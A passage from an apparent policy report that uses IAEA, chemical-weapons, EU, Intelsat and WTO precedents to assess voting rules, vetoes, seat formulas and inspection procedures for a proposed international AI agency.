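If the middle column represents proposals with doubtful evidence and the right-hand column represents well-supported ones, raising the threshold from eight votes to ten stops most of the doubtful proposals and very few of the good ones. Raising it from ten to twelve stops nearly all the remaining doubtful proposals, but also almost a third of the good ones that would have passed. On these assumptions, a two-thirds threshold looks like a sensible compromise.

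However, this result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that good proposals attract more votes than bad ones. If each member would vote to harass an unpopular country's company with probability 0.8, and to pause a popular country's dangerous training run with probability 0.5, the same two-thirds rule would approve the harassment 94% of the time and the justified pause 15% of the time.

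The other assumption is that members vote independently, but states often vote in blocs. Suppose that five of the 15 members always vote together while the other ten decide separately. The chance that a doubtful proposal gets ten votes doubles, from 15% to 31%, and the chance for a well-supported proposal falls from 94% to 82%. Because five votes now depend on one decision, the two-thirds rule is less effective both at blocking doubtful proposals and at passing well-supported ones. Members can also make the same mistake because they all rely on the same report from the secretariat, and no voting threshold does much to prevent that.

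### Absences and abstentions

The effect of a voting threshold depends on whether it is a fraction of all members or only of those who vote. The ISIA council has 15 members and a quorum of two-thirds, so ten members can take decisions. Changes to the FLOP thresholds need a majority of members "present and voting". If ten members attend and vote, six of them can confirm a change, which is 40% of the council. This could happen even if nobody acts in bad faith, because the council votes if it has not reached consensus within 24 hours, and some members may not get instructions from their capitals in time. The IAEA normally gives at least 72 hours' notice of a board meeting, according to its *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*.

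Abstentions can further lower the number of votes needed. Under the IAEA rules, only members who vote yes or no count as "present and voting". The ISIA draft does not define the phrase. If its council adopted the IAEA's definition and five of the ten members present abstained, a vote of three to two would be enough to change the global rules.

The quorum also means that if six members stayed away, the council could not decide anything. A threshold that the director-general had tightened in an emergency would then lapse after 30 days, so a group too small to win a vote could undo the change by not attending.

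For challenge inspections, the article on inspections in If Anyone Builds It calls for a majority "of the Executive Council", which probably means eight votes however many members attend. Stating every threshold this way, as a share of all members, would deal with most of the problems caused by low attendance, but it would also make each abstention count as a vote against.

The IAEA needs two-thirds of the votes cast to appoint a director-general. In 2009 its board deadlocked when the leading candidate, Yukiya Amano of Japan, fell one vote short, as The Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head* reports. He won that July with 23 votes to 11 and one abstention. Had the abstaining member voted against him, he would have fallen short again. The threshold delayed the decision by a few months but stopped neither an abuse nor a justified act. The delay did little harm because the previous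 director-general was still in office.

### The IAEA's votes on Iran

The IAEA's board needs only a simple majority for nearly everything except the budget and the choice of director-general. Its votes on Iran are the best evidence of how this rule works when members disagree about a serious accusation.

The board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations in September 2005. Anna Langenbach of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies writes that the board had voted only twice in the previous two decades and otherwise passed its resolutions by consensus. Iran hoped for support from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that held 15 of the board's 35 seats, but only Venezuela voted against the resolution. Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) records that India voted in favour and Russia and China abstained. Five months later, when the board reported Iran to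 the UN Security Council, Russia and China voted in favour, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006).

By 2025 they had changed sides. Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed a new finding of non-compliance that June (Jones, *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*, 2025). Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran stopped cooperating with the agency. The board demanded full cooperation in November 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*) and a full account of Iran's enriched uranium in June 2026 (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure*, 2026). It reported Iran to the Security Council again that September (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

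| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Would it pass if two-thirds of all 35 members (24) had to vote yes? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | No | Langenbach |
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Yes | Iran Watch |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | No | Jones |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | No | Arms Control Association |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | No | ExchangeMonitor |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | No | Arms Control Association |

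All six resolutions would also have passed under a rule of two-thirds of the votes cast, most of them easily. Under a rule of two-thirds of all members, five of the six would have failed. The two rules differ in how they treat abstentions, and for the IAEA that difference matters far more than the choice between a majority and two-thirds.

Members have good reasons to abstain. Langenbach notes that within a month of the 2005 vote, Iran had banned imports from several of the countries that voted yes. Under the present rule, a government that privately believes the evidence but fears for its exports can abstain and let the resolution pass. If abstentions counted as votes against, it would have to choose between protecting its exports and helping the resolution pass. An AI agency would often face this problem, since a country that sells advanced chips or access to models can easily punish its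 customers. The IAEA elects its officers by secret ballot but votes on resolutions by show of hands or roll call. Secret votes on inspections might help, but citizens could then not hold their governments to account for how they voted.

It is harder to judge whether the low threshold allowed an abuse. Iran had failed to declare nuclear activities and facilities before the 2005 finding, so a rule that blocked that finding would have caused paralysis. The recent votes are more open to argument. The UK government (2026), speaking for the four sponsors, based their case on safeguards concerns that Iran had left unanswered for more than six years. Iran's mission called the June 2026 resolution political and the vote "shaky", according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*. In September, Iran's ambassador argued that the military strikes had made safe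 access to the bombed sites impossible.

Iran has a point about procedure, because the United States sponsored and voted for complaints about access to sites it had bombed, and the IAEA has no rule to exclude a member with such an interest. But nobody disputes that inspectors were denied access, and a finding limited to that fact seems justified whoever proposed it.

The simple majority has also been less dangerous than it looks, because the board can't punish anyone severely. It can report a state to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. After 27 board members, including Russia and China, voted to report Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. After the September 2026 vote, which Russia and China opposed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) considered penalties unlikely. The sponsors of the 2005 resolution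 had understood that broad support matters, so they dropped an immediate referral from their first draft to satisfy members who wanted more time for diplomacy. If an AI agency's council could itself cut off a country's chips, it wouldn't need the Security Council's approval, so the IAEA's record doesn't show that a simple majority would be safe there.

Arrears also affect the count. One member could not vote in September 2026 because it owed the agency money, and Venezuela, which had voted against both earlier resolutions, reportedly could not take part that June. Neither absence changed the result. On a council of 15, however, one vote might decide the result, so a late payment could determine whether inspectors go in.

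Another IAEA rule would suit an AI agency. The board can't reconsider a proposal within four months of accepting or rejecting it unless two-thirds of those voting agree. This stops a sponsor from bringing back a defeated proposal on a day when its opponents are away. An AI agency would need a much shorter period, or an exception for new evidence, because a training run can finish in less than four months.

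### Seat formulas

A supermajority protects a group of states only if enough of them sit on the council. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces how the IAEA settled who would sit on its board. An early American draft had 16 seats. Ten would go to the countries that contributed the most technical help and nuclear material, and the conference of all members would elect only six. Burma feared a monopoly, and India warned of a colonial situation in the atomic age. Belgium, which then produced uranium ore, replied that producers had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without them.

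The negotiators of the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute settled in 1956 on a board of 23 seats spread over eight regions, which diplomats came to call a "delicate balance". Today the outgoing board designates 13 of the 35 members each year, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22. Because the elected members outnumber the designated ones, the technological powers can't pass a resolution by themselves, even though the board names some of its own successors.

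The formula's main weakness is that it barely changes. In 1999 the members adopted an amendment to enlarge the board, and Mayhew reports that it had still not entered into force in 2026. Two-thirds of all members must accept it, and the IAEA notes, in an appeal to governments to do so, that this number rises as new countries join. Each new member that has no view therefore makes it harder to bring the amendment into force. Here the supermajority requirement has blocked a justified act, or at least one that the members had already approved.

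Mayhew also describes an exception. An amendment on the designated seats, negotiated with the aim of giving China a place, took only six years from its adoption in 1984. Reform seems easier when it makes room for one important country than when it redistributes seats among many.

The ISIA draft would make its council even harder to reform, because every state would have to accept any change to the five permanent seats. The IAEA's designated seats can at least pass to countries whose technology advances. Under the ISIA draft, France and Russia would keep permanent seats, while the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to print advanced chips, would have to win an election every two years. The draft leaves the regional division of the other ten seats to an annex, which the conference could revise only on the council's recommendation, so the council could block any redistribution of those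 seats.

A balanced board lets smaller countries outvote great powers. In November 2022 the IAEA's board called on Russia to withdraw from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, although Russia and China voted against the resolution. Russia replied that the resolution went beyond the agency's mandate, according to Interfax's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution calling on Russia to withdraw its* (2022). The vote protected Ukraine's legal position, but Russian troops stayed at the plant. If an AI agency's board outvoted the United States or China, it might likewise fail to change that country's conduct.

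### Votes to start and votes to stop an inspection

Weapons treaties also differ in whether the council votes to stop an inspection or to start one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of 51 council members vote for it.

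Suppose that every member of each council is as likely to support an inspection as to oppose it. By the binomial formula, the inspection would go ahead about 99.9% of the time under the chemical rule and about 13% of the time under the test-ban rule.

Where an inspection goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it, a guilty state needs 31 members to vote its way to escape inspection, but a state that demands an inspection to learn trade secrets needs only 11 members who decline to oppose it. Where the board must vote to start an inspection, 22 members can protect a guilty state by voting against it or abstaining. The test-ban negotiators accepted that risk partly because several governments worried about inspectors near their military sites.

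Neither rule has much of a record. No state asked for a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the chemical convention, so the vote to stop one has never blocked an abusive or a justified inspection. States may have feared embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, or a retaliatory request. The threat of an inspection may also have deterred some violations, but that would be very hard to show. The chemical case suggests that a low voting barrier isn't enough to make governments use a power. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

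The ISIA draft follows the test-ban model but sets a lower threshold, requiring eight of 15 votes to start an inspection. It does not bar the accuser or the accused from voting, so in a close case the accused country could cast the deciding vote against an inspection.

The chemical rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, would give data centre operators less time to delete files before an AI agency's inspectors arrived. But those inspectors might come close to secrets worth billions of dollars, so an abusive visit could do far more harm than one to a chemical plant. The case for the rule is therefore strongest for visits that only count chips or read power meters, and weakest where inspectors could reach model weights. Requiring a vote to start seems better for pausing a training run or confiscating hardware, because a wrongful order does damage at once.

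### Two majorities at once in the European Union

The European Union (EU) uses a different kind of supermajority for most of its laws. A proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, passes in the Council of national ministers if at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. The first condition prevents a few large countries from passing laws by themselves, and the second prevents a group of small countries with a minority of the population from doing so.

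States with more than 35% of the population can block a proposal, but only if there are at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy have well over 35% between them but can't block a law without a fourth country. The rule guards against a few powerful members causing paralysis. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

The blocking minority has sometimes stopped measures that critics considered abusive. In October 2025 Denmark, then chair of the Council, dropped a planned vote on a law that could have forced messaging services to scan private messages for images of child abuse. Germany had refused to support the proposal, and without Germany it could not win the backing of countries with 65% of the EU's population. The next month, governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning. People who saw the scanning as mass surveillance will say the threshold stopped an abuse,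 while many child-protection groups will say it stopped a justified act. The minority narrowed the proposal rather than ending it, which may be the most useful thing a blocking minority can do.

The supermajority threshold did not stop EU ministers from voting in September 2015 to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other EU countries, over the opposition of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. The EU's court later upheld the decision, so it was not an abuse in the sense of exceeding the Council's powers. Hungary still took in nobody under the scheme. An outvoted government could refuse to comply even though the EU has a strong court and large subsidies it can withhold.

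An AI agency could copy the double majority by requiring agreement from most council members and from members that together hold most of the world's computing power. This would give the United States and China more weight than the ISIA draft does without giving either a formal veto, provided that neither had enough computing power to block a decision alone. The United States probably does at present, so the agency would need something like the EU's four-country rule. The comparison is also weak because EU ministers usually negotiate a law for months or years, while an AI agency might have to decide within a day whether to stop a training run.

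### Weighted votes and the Intelsat plan

An organisation can also give some countries more votes than others, instead of counting countries twice. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes this for a body that would build advanced AI as well as restrict it. Forethought defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. It presents the plan as rough and tentative.

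The model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its partners created in 1964 to run communications satellites. Under the original agreement, the United States held most of the votes but needed the support of partners with another 12.5% for important decisions. For some decisions, this figure fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Lowering the threshold over time is one way to reduce paralysis, but it also gives the largest member a reason to wait.

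In Forethought's version, votes follow shares of ownership. The United States would hold 52%. Eight other founding members, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models on their own. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other governments and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The Banzhaf index measures this kind of voting power. It considers every combination of members that could pass a proposal and counts how often each member is critical, meaning that the combination would fail without it. A member's index is its share of all these cases. For example, if three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and a proposal needs 51, the largest member is critical three times and the other two once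 each. Their indices are 60%, 20% and 20%, so the member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with one.

With 52% of the votes and a simple majority rule, the United States is critical in every winning combination and no other member ever is, so its Banzhaf index is 100%. The other founders could still argue, delay and threaten to leave, but their votes would never change a result.

The plan requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including what goals developers may give the AI, when to deploy a model, which countries are in good standing, and amendments to the treaty. The main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree. With nine founders this means six, so the United States would need five partners. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this second requirement.

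The omission matters because, if companies bought the whole 23% for sale and the organisation counted only shares with voting rights, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then take every major decision alone and even amend the treaty. This would happen only if companies bought almost all the shares on offer. If other governments bought just two of the 23 points, the American share of the votes would fall below two-thirds.

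The treaty text doesn't specify whether shares without votes count towards the total, which can greatly change each country's voting power. Only the nine founders might vote, because the plan gives board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and most other countries might fall short. Suppose this happens and the eight smaller founders hold equal shares. If only voting shares count, the United States has 52 of 67 and decides alone. If all shares count, the founders have 67% between them, barely more than two-thirds, so every one of them must agree. New Zealand would then have the same Banzhaf index as the United States, 11%.

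The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a group of close American allies. New Zealand would rarely defy the United States, and the American government might not find it hard to get five partners to support a questionable decision. The condition on founding members would still force it to explain itself to someone else. Restoring that condition to the treaty would take one sentence, and it would protect the other founders however the remaining shares were sold.

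## Consensus and the single-member veto

Some organisations let any single member block a decision. The main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its 166 members and settles their disputes. By December 2019, the United States had stopped the WTO's appeals court from working by refusing to let the other members appoint judges.

### Consensus in the WTO

Under Article IX of the Marrakesh Agreement, the treaty that created the WTO in 1995, members decide by consensus, which exists if no member present at the meeting formally objects. This is slightly easier than unanimity, because a member can stay silent or stay away without blocking a decision. Consensus is still hard to reach among 166 members. If each had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass only 19% of the time. In practice, governments often drop an objection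 that nobody else shares, because they will want support on something else later, though a very large economy can more easily hold out alone.

If consensus fails, the WTO's *Article IX* provides for a vote, normally decided by a majority of the votes cast, with one vote per member. Members hardly ever vote, and they disagree about whether they still can. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu 2026) explains that Australia considers voting still lawful and the veto only a habit. African, Caribbean and Pacific states reply that three-quarters of a century of practice has made consensus the real rule. The council of the chemical weapons inspectorate may likewise settle matters of substance by a two-thirds vote but has generally sought consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. A right to vote can evidently fall out of use unless the treaty sets a time for the vote,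 as the ISIA draft does by having its council vote after 24 hours without consensus.

The consensus rule is also very hard to change, because an amendment to it takes effect only if every member accepts it. Any state can therefore keep its veto by refusing. Three-quarters of the members can adopt a binding interpretation of the treaty, but they may not use one to get around the amendment rules.

WTO members can even block agreements that would not bind them. Naidu reports that 66 members concluded an agreement on electronic commerce and that its supporters asked twice in 2025 to bring it into the WTO's legal framework but did not get consensus. Switzerland has suggested an understanding that members will not block decisions that don't affect their interests or require them to implement anything. Argentina would require a member that objects to such an agreement to give written reasons and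 show that a vital national interest is at stake. The Swiss idea would do little in an AI agency, since almost any government can argue that another country's powerful AI affects its interests. A duty to give reasons seems more useful, because other states could compare the reasons a government gives in different cases.

### Reverse consensus for rulings

Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a ruling by a panel of trade experts needed consensus to take effect, so the losing state could block it. The WTO's founders reversed the rule. A panel's ruling now takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it or one of the parties appeals. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) calls this the "negative consensus decision rule." Rejection is very unlikely because the winning state would have to agree to it.

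The same rule applies to setting up a panel, but only from the second request onward. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs in November 2026. If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the panel will be set up unless every member, including Brazil, opposes it.

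In return for giving up their veto over rulings, WTO members gained the right to appeal to the Appellate Body, a court of seven judges who served four-year terms, renewable once. Three of them heard each case. But members still appointed the judges by ordinary consensus, so any one member could block an appointment.

The WTO's founders had dealt with this problem for panels by letting either party ask the director-general to choose the members if the parties cannot agree within 20 days. The Appellate Body had no such procedure, which is why the WTO still has working panels but no working appeals court.

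### How the Appellate Body lost its judges

In May 2016, the United States refused to support a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge. It objected to rulings he had joined, and said more than two-thirds of the legal analysis in one of them was unnecessary to decide the case. The other six judges warned that tying reappointment to particular rulings could damage trust in their independence. Members agreed on a successor to Chang that November, but from 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment.

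| Date | Departure | Judges left |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández's second term ends | 6 |
| August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim resigns to become South Korea's trade minister | 5 |
| December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche's second term ends | 4 |
| September 2018 | Shree Servansing's first term ends, and the United States refuses him a second | 3 |
| December 2019 | The terms of Ujal Singh Bhatia and Thomas Graham end | 1 |
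| November 2020 | Hong Zhao's term ends | 0 |

The court could not take new appeals after December 2019 because it had fewer than three judges. Some lawyers proposed appointing judges by a vote, but the dispute rules require consensus for these appointments, and members did not try voting.

The United States could close the court without persuading anyone or winning a vote. A veto usually preserves the existing situation, but the judges served fixed terms, so the United States only had to object to new appointments and wait for those terms to end.

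### The American complaints and the replies

A report by METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists five American complaints. The Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. Its judges kept hearing cases after their terms had ended. The Appellate Body also gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer, reviewed the meaning of members' domestic laws and treated its own reports as precedent. These complaints reflected a broader one, that the judges had created obligations no state had agreed to.

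The best-known example concerns "zeroing", an American method of measuring dumping (selling goods abroad for less than at home). Suppose a company sells one machine in the United States for $10 less than at home and another for $10 more. The differences cancel out, so there is no dumping on average, but American officials would have counted the second difference as zero and found average dumping of $5. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States replied that the treaty did not forbid the method and that it required panels to accept any permissible reading by national authorities.

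The complaint about deadlines is hard to answer, because the rules state that no appeal may exceed 90 days. Defenders of the court pointed out that appeals had become more complex and the vacancies made delays worse. They had a better reply to the complaint about expired terms, because the court's procedures had long allowed judges to finish cases they had started, as many other courts do. Whether the court overreached is more a matter of opinion, since somebody has to decide what a vague treaty clause means, and the losing state will often think the interpretation was invented.

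The United States did have another legal remedy. Three-quarters of the members could have adopted an interpretation that corrected the court. But the members had never adopted one by 2019, and a country that had just lost a case would have struggled to find that many supporters.

In 2019, David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that restated the 90-day limit, restricted service by judges whose terms had ended and reminded the court not to add to members' obligations. The United States rejected it, arguing that judges who had ignored the existing rules might ignore the restated ones. That worry is reasonable, but it leaves unclear what reform would have satisfied the United States.

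At the November 2026 meeting, the United States blocked for the 102nd time a proposal to start choosing judges, again citing its list of 56 examples of overreach from 2000 to 2019. Colombia, speaking for 132 members, replied that the dispute rules oblige members to fill vacancies as they arise. If Colombia is right, the United States is breaking the rules by using its veto. But if another member won a ruling that said so, the United States could appeal to the same court, which has no judges to hear the case.

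### Appeals into the void

A WTO panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and appeals now stay pending indefinitely because the Appellate Body has no judges. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". It restores the veto that losing states gave up in 1995. By April 2025, parties had appealed 32 rulings this way, 11 of them in cases against the United States, according to the Wikipedia article *Appellate Body*.

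Other governments have also used the gap. Indonesia appealed in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports. In January 2026 a panel ruled that American tax credits for using domestic content broke trade rules (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). The United States appealed the next month, while still blocking the appointment of judges to hear the appeal (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

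Members still use the dispute system, however. They brought 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* found that panels still follow the Appellate Body's old rulings, so the United States closed the court without getting rid of the precedents it disliked.

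In 2020, 16 WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, as Pelc recounts. They promised to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitrators, which the WTO's rules allow. By October 2025 the arrangement had 58 members and covered 59.5% of world trade, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). Barbados later became the 60th member, as Nation News' *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes* reports. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, the EU and Japan as participants, but not the United States or India.

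*Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that arbitration is mandatory only between participants, so a dispute with an outsider can still be left unresolved by an appeal to the closed Appellate Body. In the first appeal under the arrangement, over Colombian duties on frozen fries from the EU, the arbitrators finished within 90 days. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay closed for years and hope that all WTO members will eventually join the arrangement. Van den Bossche was one of the Appellate Body judges whom members could not replace in 2017.

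### WTO reform in 2026

Members missed their own 2024 deadline for repairing the dispute system. Ministers discussed reform for a day in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 without a meaningful result (Trade β Blog, *TIMELINE*, 2026). In May the new chair of the dispute body, Brazil's Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, said he intended to resume the talks (Kanth, *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks*, 2026). By late November members had held three information sessions, including one on making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void by abolishing all appeals.

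Members are also discussing broader reform, but in October they still disagreed on whether to revisit the existing rules at all, according to the WTO (2026). Trade β Blog summed up the talks that month in the title of its post, *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

The United States wants members to adopt an interpretation under which adjudicators would record a state's claim of essential security without reviewing it. If an AI agency adopted the same rule, its tribunal would have little left to decide, because governments would describe most disputes about advanced AI as security matters.

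### A check that worked, or a check that destroyed another

On one reading, the American veto worked as a check should. States had given the court limited powers, the judges arguably exceeded them, and no state could refuse to be bound by a ruling. Blocking appointments was the only effective remedy left, and every member had accepted the consensus rule when it joined.

On the other reading, the United States used its veto to disable another check, the Appellate Body. That body restrained governments, including powerful ones, that broke their trade promises. The United States was the most frequent defendant in WTO disputes, so it had a reason to weaken the Appellate Body whether or not the judges had exceeded their powers.

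The American complaints were partly justified, but the veto was a poor remedy. It ended appeals in disputes that did not involve the United States, and after seven years it has not produced a reformed court. If a rule had let, say, two-thirds of the members set aside a particular ruling, they could have judged whether the court had overreached while keeping it open.

The danger comes mainly from combining fixed terms with a veto over appointments. If an AI agency has a body that can rule against states, no single state should be able to keep that body's seats empty. Drafters could let an outside party fill a seat after a deadline, as with WTO panels, or let judges serve until their successors are appointed. The second option would have kept the WTO's Appellate Body working, but it would have made permanent a practice the United States objected to.

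### A council of two

The Coalition draft gives the United States and China a much stronger position than any WTO member has. Either can block a council decision, and together they can make one without anyone else's agreement.

The rule prevents either country from using the council or the technical body against the other country. But the draft sets no deadline for vetoing the technical body's decisions and does not require reasons, so a government could let a decision stand for months and then cancel it during an unrelated dispute.

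A member cannot use its veto to force an official to act. Suppose the director-general favours China and ignores signs of a secret data centre there. Recalling her takes both countries' consent, so the United States could not remove her before her four-year term ended and would have to rely on its own intelligence.

The draft also repeats the WTO's mistake over appointments. Both countries must agree on a director-general, and the draft has no rule for what happens if a term ends without a successor. A government that disliked the agency's work could therefore leave it without a head, much as the United States left the Appellate Body without judges. No one could then adjust a computing threshold in an emergency, for example, because only the director-general has that power.

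The United States and China would each have more to lose from using the veto to disable the technical body than the United States had in the WTO. If the body stopped working, each might suspect the other of secretly building a superintelligence, and the draft allows military action against such a project as a last resort. That risk should discourage casual use of the veto, but it also makes a deadlock far more dangerous than an unresolved trade dispute.

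Consensus looks like the wrong rule for inspections. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear arms treaties as precedents, but New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, gave each side the right to 18 inspections a year without needing the other's approval for each one. The Coalition draft could do the same through reverse consensus, which in a council of two would let either country order an inspection alone. The cap of 20 inspections a year would limit harassment. A government could still refuse inspections, as Russia did from 2022, but it would be openly violating the agreement instead of using a lawful veto.

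Other states should worry more about what the two powers could do together. With the director-general's help, each could let the other's leading company exceed the training limit for a project she deems safe, and the agreement does not require her to publish such exemptions. The two could also order inspections in South Korea or amend the agreement over the objections of every other member. In the WTO, by contrast, India or a small African state can block a deal between Washington and Beijing. Naidu finds that the African Group and the least developed countries are among those who defend the existing consensus rule, which gives them the same power to object as the largest economies.

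Rivalry between the United States and China offers some protection, but only when they disagree. Other states could not easily copy the interim trade arrangement, because it binds only its own members and the decisions these states would want to appeal come from the two powers. Their best opportunity is before they join the agency, when those that supply chips or chipmaking machines can still demand changes in return for joining.

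Other countries could ask for seats on the council, but each new member would get a veto. If each member had a 10% chance of blocking a justified action, independently of the others, a council of two would approve it 81% of the time, a council of five 59% and a council of ten 35%. The United States and China would therefore have a defensible reason to refuse new members.

A collective veto for the other members would have fewer drawbacks. For example, a third of them could be allowed to block amendments and exemptions, but not inspections in the United States or China. This would prevent the two powers from rewriting the rules for everyone else, without slowing their efforts to verify each other's compliance. The veto would sometimes delay a justified tightening of the limits, but the director-general's power to change thresholds for 30 days would cover the most urgent cases.

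## Separating inspection from judgement and enforcement

Vetoes and voting thresholds limit what a council can decide. Another kind of check divides the work among separate bodies. One gathers evidence, a second decides whether a state broke the rules, and a third chooses the penalty.

Investigators who have pursued a suspicion for months tend to read new evidence as confirming it. Someone new to the case is more likely to notice an innocent explanation. Inspectors who can't punish anyone also have less to gain by exaggerating, and a council that wants to punish a country can't easily invent evidence if it doesn't employ the inspectors.

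If inspectors wrongly accuse 10% of innocent states and a separate board wrongly upholds 20% of those accusations, only 2% of innocent states are condemned. But if the inspectors catch 90% of guilty states and the board upholds 80% of those cases, only 72% of guilty states are condemned. If a third body then acts on half of the board's findings, 36% of guilty states face a penalty. The board also has to check the evidence itself to protect innocent states, because if it trusts every report, it condemns all 10% of those wrongly accused.

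### The IAEA's chain

The best-known example of this separation is in Article XII of the IAEA's statute. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director-general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. According to *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, the report also goes through the deputy director-general for safeguards. The board decides whether the state broke its obligations. If it did, the board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials. Economic sanctions are a matter for the Security Council.

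Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, the board can act if inspectors are unable to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. It does not have to prove that diversion took place. Before acting, the board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance. Arbitrators can hear most disputes under the agreement, but not a dispute about the board's finding that inspectors were unable to rule out diversion.

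The board must formally report any non-compliance it finds, but it has wide discretion over whether to make a finding. The director-general reported Iran's failures in 2003, and the board waited until 2005 to make its finding while European governments negotiated. In 2004 the agency reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea had disclosed the experiments itself and cooperated, which is a fair reason for leniency. Still, a government that expects selective enforcement can cite this case, and separate inspectors could not have prevented it, because the board made the decision.

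### Limits on the inspectors

The director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposes each inspector to a state by name, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also withdraw its acceptance later. In September 2023 Iran used this right to remove about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors working there. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director-general can refer them to the board. The drafts for an international AI agency copy the right to refuse inspectors but not the referral to the board.

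Confidentiality rules limit what inspectors can collect and share. The agency may require only the minimum information it needs, and it must be ready to examine especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises instead of taking copies. It may not pass what it learns to any other state, except that it may give board members specific information to the extent its work requires.

The Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement, gives inspectors access to more places but limits how they use that access. PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* quotes the protocol's rule that the agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" try to verify what a state declares under it, so inspectors choose particular places to visit. The state can ask for managed access, which lets it hide secrets the inspectors don't need. It might cover a machine or switch off a screen, for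 example, as long as the inspectors can still establish whether undeclared nuclear material is present.

Managed access would work well for counting chips or reading power meters in a data centre, but it would be harder to use when inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. A nuclear inspector can wipe a cloth over a covered machine and later test the cloth for uranium, without learning how the machine works. The closest equivalent for AI is probably to rerun a sample of the declared work on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match. Both AI drafts list rerunning as a possible method, but neither requires a sealed computer.

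A special inspection lets the agency go beyond the usual sites when a state's information is inadequate. The agency must consult the state and obtain its agreement. If the state refuses, the board can demand access as an urgent matter, but it can't force entry.

The main test of special inspections came in North Korea, where, as Scher and colleagues note, the IAEA demanded one after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused in early 1993 and announced that it would leave the nuclear treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. The agency did not demand a special inspection of Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, even though Syria later refused access to related sites. Requiring consent protects states from abusive searches, but it has made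 special inspections almost useless against a state with something to hide.

### How national intelligence compromised UNSCOM

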